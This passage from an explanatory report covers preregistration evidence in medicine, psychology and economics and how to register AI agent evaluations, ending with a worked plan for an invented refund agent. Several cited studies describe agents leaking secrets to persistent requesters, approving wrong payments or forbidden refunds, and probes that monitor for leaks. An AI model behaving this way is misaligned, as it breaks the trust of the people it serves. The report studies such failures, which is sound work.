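NHLBI began funding 18 of the 25 later trials before the register opened, so their teams must have registered them after the work had started. Registering late can still stop a team from switching outcomes at publication, but it doesn't prove that the team chose the outcome before seeing any data.

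Large trials often find no benefit, whether or not registration is required. Of the 120 very large trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Compared with that rate, Kaplan and Irvin's 57% for trials published before 2000 looks high, and their 8% for later trials looks low. They do not claim that registration caused the fall.

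### Registered reports in psychology

Registered reports go further than ordinary preregistration because a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers.

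It is hard to explain the 96% without some kind of selection. Let h be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let power be the chance that a study detects a real effect. With a 5% false-positive rate:

share of positive results = h × power + (1 − h) × 0.05

If half the hypotheses were true and studies had 80% power, 42.5% of results would be positive, close to the figure for registered reports. To reach 96%, researchers would need at least 96% power even if every hypothesis were true, and psychology studies often have too few participants for that.

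The gap between the two kinds of paper reflects more than p-hacking. Registered reports also stop journals from rejecting studies because of null results, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes an early form of registered report in parapsychology, where most scientists expect no real effects. Those reports also produced fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

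### Ordinary preregistration in psychology

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports to isolate the effect of ordinary preregistration. It took 193 preregistered studies that had earned a badge or a prize and paired each with a study from the same year that cited similar work but was not preregistered.

| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
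|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

Van den Akker and colleagues found statistically significant differences between preregistered and non-preregistered studies in sample sizes and in power analyses, which calculate how many participants a study needs to detect an effect. Vaccaro cites their study as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but they did not find a significant difference in either.

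Their result doesn't rule out an effect of preregistration on the share of positive results. If the share for the other studies is 68%, the share for preregistered studies could be from about 55% to 79%, given the 99% confidence interval. The researchers also had to count results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, they counted the results that matched a registered hypothesis. The other studies had no registered hypotheses, so the researchers counted nearly everything in the results section, including minor results that were less likely to be positive. This could have hidden a real difference.

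Earlier comparisons that included registered reports did find a lower share of positive results in preregistered papers. Van den Akker and colleagues cite Schäfer and Schwarz, who found 64% positive results in preregistered papers and 79% in others, and Toth and colleagues, who found 48% and 66%. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz also found a median effect of 0.16 in preregistered papers and 0.36 in the rest. Researchers choose whether to preregister, so none of these studies can separate the effect of preregistration from the habits of the researchers who choose it.

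Van den Akker and colleagues departed from their plan when they compared positive results. They had realised that some preregistered studies predicted no effect, which made the comparison unfair, so they excluded those predictions. They disclosed the change and also reported the planned analysis, which gave almost the same answer (p = .98 instead of .96), so readers can see that the change did not produce the finding.

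### Registration with and without a detailed plan

In economics, researchers can register a trial without saying much about how they will analyse it. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) could therefore study registration and detailed planning separately, using 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials in leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of these studies before the trial ended, and 44 of the 83 included a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses and how to test them.

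Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking by counting results on either side of the threshold for significance. A result is significant at the 5% level if its z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is above 1.96. Without p-hacking or selective publication, about as many results should fall just above 1.96 as just below it.

Registration alone made no clear difference to the share of near-threshold results that were significant. Significant results were about 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones, with or without registration. Among registered trials, however, the share of near-threshold results that were significant was about ten percentage points lower in papers with a pre-analysis plan than in those without one. Significant results in registered trials were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones with a plan, and 2.09 times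 as likely without one.

These figures suggest that the details matter more than the act of registering, but other results weaken that evidence. Brodeur and colleagues found no such difference around the 10% significance threshold, and around the 5% threshold, trials with a plan did no better than unregistered trials. The trials registered without a plan may therefore have been unusually prone to p-hacking for some other reason. Brodeur and colleagues call this unplanned part of their analysis exploratory, and they warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory.

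Studies of registration in medicine have found mixed results. Fang and Humphreys found that p-values near the significance thresholds did not change after medical journals began to require registration. Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced the bias towards sponsors' drugs.

### Switched outcomes

A registered plan does little good if the published paper departs from it and nobody notices. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the protocol or register entry written before the trial began. The CONSORT reporting guidelines allow outcomes to change if the paper discloses and explains the change, so the team counted only undisclosed changes.

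Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes without disclosing that these were new, an average of more than five per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Both said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although papers they published included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial.

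Some of the editors' objections have merit. *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that planned outcomes can prove unsuitable, which justifies changing them but not concealing the change. *JAMA* pointed out that authors need not report every secondary outcome in one paper, so some of the missing results may have appeared elsewhere.

An undisclosed change of outcome also doesn't prove that researchers were seeking a significant result. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of earlier work that included eight studies of this question. Switching favoured significant results in half of the trials, though the reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate because they couldn't see every outcome the researchers had measured.

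### Vague plans and unreported deviations

Other plans are too vague for anyone to tell whether the researchers followed them. Bakker, of Tilburg University, gives the example of a plan to remove participants who "do not follow the instructions seriously". This could mean people who gave the same answer to every question, or those who answered very quickly or very slowly.

Bakker's team scored psychology preregistrations from 0 to 3 on how tightly they restricted 29 kinds of choice. The median was 0.57 for plans written on an open-ended form and 0.81 for those on a form with detailed instructions. The best plan scored 1.47. The scoring was strict, since a plan could get full marks only by explicitly ruling out any deviation, but some plans were so unclear that the team struggled to count the hypotheses.

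Researchers also depart from clear plans without telling readers. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Researchers followed their plan completely in only two of them. They disclosed all their deviations in one study and none in nine. Readers could not tell from the badge whether the researchers had kept to their plan.

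### A retracted paper about rigour

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86% of their new findings held up when they repeated the experiments. They credited practices such as preregistration and large samples. One co-author was the director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. The journal retracted the paper in 2024.

Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, pointed out that the replicability analyses in a now-retracted paper had not been preregistered, although the paper said they had. The researchers had first planned to study a different outcome, whether merely investigating a phenomenon makes it weaker. The retraction notice also lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" as a concern.

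In an earlier critique, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), Bak-Coleman and Devezer pointed out that the study was observational, so it could not show that the practices had caused the high replication rate. Even perfect registration of the analysis would not have fixed this separate problem.

Hill (2024) reports in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* that the authors said they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors". Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, is less forgiving in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The retracted paper claimed that its pilot studies were preregistered, but Jessica found only a handful of those plans. Reviewers had also asked about the pilots before publication. Gelman, commenting on the post,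 does not dispute the retraction but notes that a great many published papers have similar faults and have not been retracted.

The retraction leaves open whether such practices make findings more replicable. For comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 55% of 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018 were successfully replicated.

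### Weak theories and bad measures

Researchers can also follow a precise plan exactly and still learn little. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reject two arguments for preregistration. The stronger argument is that it solves statistical problems, such as the build-up of false positives over many tests. They reply that a test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. They also see little reason to believe the weaker argument, that writing a plan makes people think harder about their theories and methods.

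Gelman and Loken's mathematics example illustrates the first point. The researcher's theory could explain an effect found only in men or only in women. Registering a prediction about men would make the p-value valid. But if the effect appeared only in women, the researcher could still keep the theory, so the test would put the theory at little risk.

Registration can't fix a bad measure. If an anxiety questionnaire mostly detects tiredness, a preregistered analysis of its scores will give an unbiased answer about tiredness rather than anxiety.

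Defenders of preregistration mostly make a narrower claim. Nosek and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* that it reduces flexibility that researchers would otherwise not notice, which helps readers distinguish planned from unplanned analyses. Lakens (2025) agrees with a description of most criticisms as "half-baked" and points out that some contradict each other. A team in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also defends preregistration, but concedes that applied behavioural research is only as good as the theories it uses.

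Some evidence suggests that plans improve thinking. In a survey with 288 responses that Lakens cites, researchers named better planning and transparency as the main benefits of preregistration, and time as the main barrier. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) sum up their survey, *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, as "better science but more work". These are researchers' own impressions, and enthusiasts may be more likely to answer. Preregistered studies also include power analyses more often, which is firmer evidence of planning, although careful researchers may simply be more likely to preregister.

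Szollosi and colleagues are right that a plan can't supply a good theory, but a researcher with a good theory can still choose a flattering analysis. In the same comment on Jessica's post, Gelman also argues that registration makes it harder to get apparently strong results from bad science, which should reduce the motivation to run sloppy studies.

### The features that seem to matter

No experiment has tested the features of registration one at a time, so the evidence on which ones matter is indirect. Three features look important: specific outcomes, a public date, and someone who compares the plan with the report.

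It is easier to see that a team has switched outcomes if the registered outcome was specific, such as "incidence of cardiac arrest" rather than "health outcomes", which covers almost anything. In the registered economics papers that Brodeur and colleagues studied, about a third of the estimates were for outcomes missing from the registration. But specific wording alone had no clear link with p-hacking, perhaps because nobody was checking.

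The registration date matters because a plan can enter a register at any time. Many of the earlier heart trials are now in ClinicalTrials.gov, but their teams added them after publishing the results. Brodeur and colleagues could not prove that they had posted their own plan before doing any analysis, so they ask readers to treat their whole study as exploratory. A study should also have only one current version of its plan. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol.

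In a registered report, the journal's reviewers compare the finished paper with the registered plan. Elsewhere, volunteers often do this, such as the critics who searched the replication project's public files. The journal that published the project then took more than seven months to investigate. Checking is slow, but people can do it accurately. Goldacre and colleagues published all their coding sheets and invited corrections, and they learned of only two errors among their 756 recorded discrepancies.

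## Registering AI evaluations, including when the logs already exist

Registration is harder to apply to AI evaluation than to medicine. A clinical trial takes years, but an evaluator can run an agent hundreds of times in an afternoon and then file a plan only for the version that did well. Evaluators also think of many questions after the runs are finished, when it is too late to file a plan before running them.

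### Proposals for new evaluations

#### PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a step-by-step protocol for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. They consider it especially useful for small and medium-sized teams that build products on existing models and have no evaluation routine of their own, which describes the online shop. Its summary, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, lists six phases:

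| Phase | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals | States what it is testing, why, and what would count as success |
| 2. Design | Chooses and justifies the test method, metrics and analysis |
| 3. Project plan | Writes a schedule and budget, then files the whole plan in a time-stamped repository |
| 4. Data collection | Runs pilots, then the full evaluation |
| 5. Analysis | Explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and tests its assumptions |
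| 6. Conclusions | Reports the findings and explains every departure from the plan |

Registering at the end of phase 3 makes the team think through its goals and methods before it collects anything. It also lets readers see whether the results later changed the goals. The plan is "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", so a team may return to an earlier phase if it documents the change.

The order of steps in phase 5 is a weakness because the team explores the data and adjusts its analysis plan before running the planned analysis. The shop's evaluator could drop the four ambiguous tasks after exploring the data and still be following the protocol. The final report would have to explain the change, so readers could discount the resulting 82%, but that score would not be a confirmatory result. A team can avoid the problem by running the registered analysis first and reporting the result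 regardless of what they find when they explore the data.

Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six examples, including a customer service agent. The examples show how to use it but do not test whether it reduces selective reporting.

#### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro offers a more detailed form, designed for behavioural experiments on AI agents.

| Item | What the researcher fixes in advance |
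|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, access date and settings, or the exact file if the model is downloadable |
| Prompts | The full text, word for word |
| Limits | Maximum tokens, time and retries |
| Unusable answers | Whether to exclude, retry or count refusals and malformed answers |
| Primary outcome | The measure, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |
| AI judge | Its version and prompt, and what to do if judges disagree or refuse |
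| Pilot history | How many prompts and models the researcher tried, and which results shaped the hypotheses |

The rule for scoring unusable answers can determine the result by itself. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, succeeds in 72 and refuses ten. It scores 72% if refusals count as failures and 80% if the evaluator excludes them. Both rules are common, so an evaluator with an 80% pass mark needs to choose one before seeing the results.

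Carro and colleagues have teams register before running pilots and then document what the pilots changed, while Vaccaro lets researchers experiment before registering but requires them to disclose what they tried. Vaccaro's order produces a more realistic plan, since few people write a good prompt on the first attempt, but it protects readers less if the disclosure is incomplete.

A plan can also include decisions that depend on early results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers switch to a backup set of harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. This rule avoids a forking path because the researchers decide in advance how to respond to either result. Researchers who evaluate agents should add the scaffold and its tools to the list of fixed items, since these also affect the score.

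#### NIST's draft guide

The US government's guide, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents its initial public draft, which was released on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The draft groups its practices into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, referred readers to AI 800-2 for issues specific to agents, such as scaffold design and reliability.

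A team that follows NIST's sequence of steps decides what it wants to know before it runs anything. Outsiders can verify this only if the team also deposits a dated copy of its objectives where the team cannot alter it.

#### Current practice

Both academic proposals aim to make registration a habit among AI evaluators, who mostly lack it. Carro and colleagues find no generally established protocol for AI evaluations outside the leading developers' own practices. They write that these developers' recent system cards give very limited information about why the company chose the benchmarks it reports, or whether it tested the model on others and left them out. By contrast, Vaccaro reports that the Open Science Framework, a registry for many fields, holds more than 100,000 public registrations.

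Standard reporting forms for AI evaluations, such as Evaluation Cards and Eval Factsheets, make methods easier to compare. But a team can fill one in after seeing its results, and Carro and colleagues warn that factsheets can then make questionable practices look respectable.

### Objections to registering cheap experiments

The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning argue that registration makes sense only when experiments are expensive. When one costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro, who quotes them, replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions until one works and readers cannot see the search. Vaccaro compares this to reviews of published studies, which researchers widely endorse registering, even though anyone can reanalyse the literature at almost no cost, because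 the author has so many choices.

The reply shows why cheap experiments need a safeguard, but not that registration is an effective one. Its effectiveness depends heavily on which tasks the registered run uses. In the earlier example, a company's best version of ten scored 75%, although all ten had a true success rate of 70%. If the company registers that version and runs it again on the same 200 tasks, an agent that behaves the same way every time will score 75% again, because it will have the same luck on those tasks. On 200 new tasks, it would score 70% on average. The plan therefore needs to specify tasks that nobody has tried.

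Being able to repeat evaluations quickly also helps honest evaluators. Testing an exploratory finding on new tasks may take them a day, whereas repeating a psychology experiment may take months, so they have less excuse for leaving the finding untested.

A related objection is that researchers can search privately and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's remedy is the pilot history. Vaccaro accepts that it relies on honesty, but a false statement on a dated public form is riskier for a researcher than saying nothing. The history would be stronger if the evaluator attached the model provider's usage records, which would at least reveal a large number of undeclared runs. They would also help if a researcher, after registering, ran the study many times and reported only the best result.

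Vaccaro disagrees with those who argue that publishing the code is enough because anyone can rerun an AI experiment. Published code reproduces only the version the researcher chose to report, Vaccaro says, and reviewers with short deadlines rarely try alternatives. This argument is convincing when only the code is published. If an evaluator also publishes all the logs, readers can calculate other metrics in minutes, as with the eight scores for the returns agent, but they still can't see runs that the evaluator left out.

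Vaccaro also considers the worry that registration would discourage unexpected discoveries. Researchers can still report such discoveries if they label them exploratory. The main drawback is that these findings need a second study before anyone relies on them.

### When the runs already exist

Vaccaro's template requires researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data. An evaluator with stored logs can't confirm this, but five safeguards can help, in different ways, to limit how much earlier results influence the analysis.

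#### Stating what people have seen

The evaluator can register the new analysis together with a list of who has seen which parts of the data, because that determines which questions are still open.

| Already seen | What a plan can still test on the same logs |
|---|---|
| The list of tasks | Any question the logs can answer |
| The overall success rate | Questions whose answers do not largely follow from that rate |
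| The grade of every run | Behaviour that the grades do not reveal, such as whether the agent quoted the policy correctly |
| The text of the failed runs | Behaviour in the successful runs, if nobody has read them |

An evaluator who knows one result can sometimes infer another. For example, very accurate agents always look consistent, so an evaluator who knows that an agent is 95% accurate takes no risk by "predicting" an outcome consistency above 0.8.

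*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) gives a clear example of such a statement. The study tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, can tell when an agent is about to reveal a secret to another agent that keeps asking for it. Raghav wrote one of the plans after collecting the test conversations. The paper states that the total number of leaks was already known by then, but that nobody had compared the probe's predictions with the outcomes.

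A statement like this stops an evaluator from presenting a known result as a prediction. It depends on people remembering and admitting what they saw, and it can't remove the influence of that knowledge. The shop could reduce that influence by having a colleague who has never opened the logs write the plan from the task list alone, although the question itself might still come from someone who had seen the answer.

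#### Holding back part of the data

READY's split between development data and held-out cases can also work for stored logs. An evaluator explores one part of the logs, finalizes the analysis, and then applies it once to a part that nobody has opened.

The evaluator should divide the logs by task rather than by run. If the shop held back one of the five runs on every task, both parts would contain the same 40 tasks. Dropping a task that the agent always fails would then raise the score on both parts, and the check would seem to succeed. Raghav likewise kept variants of one conversation, and reruns that shared a history, on the same side of every split.

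Holding back tasks makes the estimates less precise. If the shop holds back 20 of its 40 tasks, the margin of error for similar tasks rises from 6–13 points to 8–19 points, depending on how much the agent's success varies from task to task. One half may also contain no rare events. If all six forbidden refunds came from two tasks, there would be a 24% chance that the held-back half contained none.

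Held-back data provides a clean check only once. An evaluator who sees a disappointing result, changes the analysis and tries again has begun to fit the analysis to the held-back data as well. The method also doesn't show whether the findings apply to different kinds of tasks, because both parts of the data come from the same test. The shop can't use it for questions about failures, because its evaluator has already read all the failed runs.

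#### Hiding the labels

Blinding lets people work with the logs without knowing which choice would help which agent. The shop could give its two task reviewers the 40 tasks without any grades. If it were comparing two agents, it could label them X and Y until it had decided what to exclude.

In a stricter version, the analyst works with shuffled grades. Suppose the logs cover two agents on the same tasks. A program randomly swaps the two agents' grades on some tasks, and the analyst writes and debugs the analysis on the result. The analyst can see how many runs are incomplete and how scores are distributed, but any difference between the agents in the shuffled data is random. When the analysis is ready, the program runs it on the real grades.

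Blinding makes it hard to favour a particular agent, but a reader may still recognise an unnamed model by its style, and an evaluator who remembers that one agent scored 75% can identify it from the score. Blinding also does not stop someone from choosing the metric that produces the most striking difference, whichever agent benefits.

#### Time-stamped hashes

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With the widely used SHA-256 method, changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code. If an evaluator publishes the hash of a plan or a set of logs and later releases the file, anyone can confirm that the file has not changed since the hash was published. The evaluator can publish a hash even when the logs contain private customer data that can't be published.

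In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) recorded hashes before the first run of each experiment. The hashes covered 29 paths in their software repository, the software environments and the task generator. Their system blocked a run if any of these had changed.

A hash doesn't show what happened before someone calculated it. The evaluator may already have read the logs or deleted inconvenient runs. They may also have hashed ten plans and later revealed only the one that worked. A public registry that lists every plan makes such selective reporting harder. Someone other than the evaluator should also record the date, because the owner of a code repository can rewrite its history.

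#### The reusable holdout

Evaluators may want to ask new questions of the same logs for years, which would soon use up an ordinary held-back part. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) designed *The reusable holdout* for this situation. A program guards the held-back data, and analysts never see it directly. They explore the open data freely and send the program questions whose answers are averages, such as a success rate after a certain exclusion. For each question, the program does the following:

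1. It calculates the answer separately on the open data and the held-back data.
2. If the two are close, it returns the answer from the open data, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-back data.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-back answer with a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that analysts can't learn much from which rule it applied.

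Suppose a company has logs on 4,000 tasks, holds back half the tasks and sets the threshold at 3 points. With one exclusion, the success rate is 78% on the open tasks and 77% on the held-back tasks, so the program returns 78%. With another, which an analyst found after many attempts, the rates are 84% and 77%. That gap exceeds the threshold, so the program might return 76.6%, and the analyst can see that most of the improvement was luck.

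The noise matters because analysts choose each question based on earlier answers, and exact answers would let them gradually fit their choices to peculiarities of the held-back tasks. Dwork and colleagues simulated this with random labels, which no classifier can predict better than chance. When they reused the held-back data in the ordinary way, a classifier looked clearly better than chance, while their method correctly showed that it was not.

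The reusable holdout needs a lot of data. If the shop split its 40 tasks in half and the agent always passed or always failed each one, the two halves would differ by more than 3 points over 80% of the time by chance, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. The method suits large benchmarks with thousands of separate tasks, if an independent group guards the data from the start. It can't help once analysts have read the logs.

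### Registering for the next model

Another way to get data that nobody has seen is to wait for a new model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers who use language models to label or generate data should:

1. develop their procedure on existing models;
2. register the exact procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible;
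3. run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

A researcher can't tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet, but if the rule for which models are eligible is vague, they could reject an inconvenient model and wait for another. The rule must therefore be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might name certain model families and set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a maximum share of invalid answers.

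#### Testing the protocol

The researchers tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. They took the true share to be zero because the reviews predate widely available language models. The second question compared calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. A dishonest researcher might want to show that people ate less on the second day, but no one had tried to change their diets, and the second day was lower in calories about half the time.

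They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some prompts were deliberately leading, such as one that described the diet programme as promising. Whenever a combination produced a false finding on one model, they checked whether it also produced one on the next model that gave valid answers. The bottom row of the table, calculated from their published results, shows how often any combination produced a false finding on any model.

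| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a false finding | At least 3% labelled as AI | Second day labelled lower at least 53% of the time |
| False findings on one model | 23 | 44 |
| Repeated on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| False findings among all usable results | 12% | 24% |

The protocol would therefore have blocked about 73% of false findings in each test. The numbers are small, so the true share could be between 54% and 88% for the reviews and between 58% and 84% for the diaries.

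For the reviews, a combination that had misled one model was about twice as likely as an average one to mislead the next, so searching kept some of its advantage. For the diaries, it was barely more likely than average, so the protocol removed nearly all the benefit of searching, but much of that benefit may have been luck. A model guessing at random would label the second day lower in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. A conventional significance test would require 59, and only two of the 184 usable diary results reached that. The diary test is therefore weak evidence about how well the protocol stops statistically significant false findings.

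Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had produced false findings on the previous model did not produce them on Grok 4.20.

#### Ways around the protocol

A determined researcher could register the combination that misled the latest model most, or the one that had misled the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of false findings under these strategies. Limiting the eligible models to one company lowered that share to as little as 50%, though the samples were small.

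Waiting for a better model would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false finding with at least one combination. A researcher free to search again could have found such a combination. Researchers could also register many combinations privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and the Open Science Framework eventually makes registrations public.

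To check whether the safeguard also hides real effects, the researchers resampled the diaries to create true differences of various sizes. The next model detected these differences about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

#### What an evaluator can learn from it

Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have faced a median wait of only 10.3 days. The larger drawback is that the result describes a new model. If the shop registered its returns test for the next model, it would learn whether that model can handle returns, but not whether the agent it has already tested can. This is a serious limitation for readiness claims, which concern a particular system. It matters less for general claims, such as that language models give in to persistent customers, because those should hold for the next model too.

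The protocol fits scanners better. The shop could write and register a rubric for spotting forbidden refunds, then have the next eligible model apply it to the stored logs. Only the labelling model is new, so the answer still concerns the original agent. This prevents the shop from adjusting the rubric until a particular scanner gives the desired count. But the evaluator could still use anything they learned from reading the logs, including which tasks to leave out.

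### Agent studies that disclose their history

#### A correction added later

Kadu and colleagues tested whether agents notice when information changes during a task. In one set of tests, an agent had to approve an insurance payment after the policy's limit had changed. Without a reminder, Claude Sonnet 5 approved the correct amount in one of ten cases. When the approval page showed the current policy, it did so in nine.

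The registered test for this comparison gave p = 0.0078. After seeing the insurance results, Kadu and colleagues also chose a Holm correction covering 12 tests in the paper. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. A p-value of 0.0078 stays below 0.05 only if its multiplier is six or less, and this one rose above 0.05 after correction. The researchers report both results and label the correction as retrospective. A late change that weakens their own finding is less suspect, but readers still need the label because the registered and corrected results lead to different conclusions.

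The plan also specified which runs to count. In the insurance tests, a run in which the limit never changed counted as a failure. In a separate set of clinic-booking tests, the researchers replaced runs in which the planned change never happened. Because either rule is defensible, it was important to choose one beforehand. When the clinic test of Sonnet 5 reached its registered cut-off with only 21 of 51 runs counted, the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

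#### Two deviations and no outside registry

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examined whether two agents working in sequence tend to fail on the same tasks. If they do, the second agent is a poor check on the first. The main experiment divided 18,000 runs equally among three conditions, in which the second agent used the same model as the first, a different model from the same company, or a model from another company. The registered prediction was that failures would overlap less in each successive condition.

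The plan named Kendall's τ as the main statistic. After seeing the results, the researchers decided to emphasise the log odds ratio instead. If a is the share of runs in which both agents fail, d the share in which neither does, and b and c the shares in which only one or only the other does, then:

τ = 2 × (a × d − b × c)

log odds ratio = log((a × d) / (b × c))

| Second agent's model | τ (registered) | Log odds ratio (chosen later) |
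|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.433 | 6.66 |
| Different model, same company | 0.365 | 4.88 |
| Different company | 0.383 | 4.67 |

The registered statistic contradicts the predicted order because the overlap rises between the second and third rows. The order looks right with the log odds ratio, but the difference between those rows is not statistically significant. A paper that reported only the right-hand column would have seemed to support the prediction better than the planned analysis did.

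The researchers had a good reason to change statistics. The different model from the same company was weaker and failed 51% of the time, compared with 37% for the second agent in each of the other conditions. This gap lowers τ even when the agents' failures are just as strongly linked. The researchers disclose the change, report both statistics for every condition, and conclude that the full three-step prediction failed. Under either statistic, failures overlapped most when the agents shared a model.

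The second deviation concerns missing data. Two smaller experiments, which used other providers' models for the first agent, had a registered target of 2,000 runs each but produced only 635 and 1,901 usable ones. In the experiment with 635, most of the missing runs were empty responses. The first agent failed once in the usable runs, a rate of 0.16%, but the rate would be about 68% if every empty response counted as a failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore treat that experiment as descriptive. Without the registered target, readers would have had less reason to ask about the missing runs.

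The evidence for the plan's date is the researchers' own code repository. They did not post the plan to an outside registry, and they acknowledge that this makes the evidence weaker. Readers can inspect the plan and the code but must request the logs.

#### Plans made at different times

Raghav reports when each analysis was finalized instead of describing the whole study as preregistered. In the main results, the probe's score is the chance that it rates a message that leaks the secret above one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

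| Model and question | When Raghav fixed the analysis | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b: will this message leak the secret? | Before collecting the test conversations | 0.91 (0.78–0.99) |
| Qwen3-32B: will a leak happen in this round or the next? | After collecting them and learning how many leaked, but before comparing predictions with outcomes | 0.68 (0.60–0.75) |
| Qwen3-32B: will this message leak the secret? | After using the same conversations for the previous question, but before scoring this probe on them | 0.98 (0.94–1.00) |

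The highest score comes from the analysis that Raghav specified last. It may well be accurate, since no test conversation influenced the probe, but it was less protected against hindsight than the 0.91 score. Raghav discloses that an earlier version of the project had already scored the test conversations, although it did not use them to fit the probes or set their alarm levels for single messages.

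The plan for gpt-oss-20b set a low standard. The test would count as a success if the bottom of the 95% interval was above 0.5, meaning that the probe was better than guessing. The probe passed easily, but it caught only 54% of the leaks at the alarm level fixed in advance. It would have failed if the plan had required it to catch 80%.

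## A worked plan for three questions from one set of runs

Suppose the online shop has built a new agent for refund requests. The shop draws 200 tasks at random from last year's requests, runs the agent five times on each and stores the 1,000 logs. Nobody has read a log or seen a grade, so the shop can still write a plan before it knows any results. The shop is invented, and so are all numbers not credited to a named source.

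The shop wants to decide how much the agent may do by itself:

- If the capability claim holds, the agent will draft refunds and staff will check each one in full.
- If the reliability claim holds too, the agent will settle common types of request, and staff will approve only the payment.
- If the readiness claim also holds, the agent will pay refunds without approval.

### The three claims

All thresholds and business figures in this table are invented.

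| Question | Exact claim | Unit of analysis | Metric | Threshold and reason | Exclusions | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent correctly resolves more than 75% of requests like last year's | Task | Average share of a task's five runs that succeed | 75%, because the shop's current software resolves that many | Faulty tasks; tasks with a server crash | The 95% interval includes 75% or less |
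| Reliability | On more than 60% of such requests, the agent would succeed five times out of five | Task | pass^5 | 60%, because staff can take over at most 40% of request types; five runs, because a common type arrives about five times a day | The same | The 95% interval includes 60% or less |
| Readiness | Fewer than 6% of such requests would lead to a forbidden refund in any of five runs | Task | Share of tasks with at least one forbidden refund | 6%, because the agent would still just pay for itself | The same | The 95% interval includes 6% or more |

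The 6% limit comes from the shop's costs, which are invented for this example. A resolved request saves $4, an unresolved one costs $1 in repeated work, and a forbidden refund costs $45. If the agent resolved 75% of 1,000 requests, paid forbidden refunds on 6% and left the other 19% unresolved, it would save $3,000 and lose $2,700 on refunds and $190 on repeated work, for a net gain of $110. The metric is conservative because a task counts against the agent even if only one of its five runs went wrong.

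Refusals, time-outs and handovers to staff count as failures to resolve the request. The whole interval has to be above the threshold, so an observed success rate of 76% would not confirm the capability claim.

### Opening 60 tasks and leaving 140 closed

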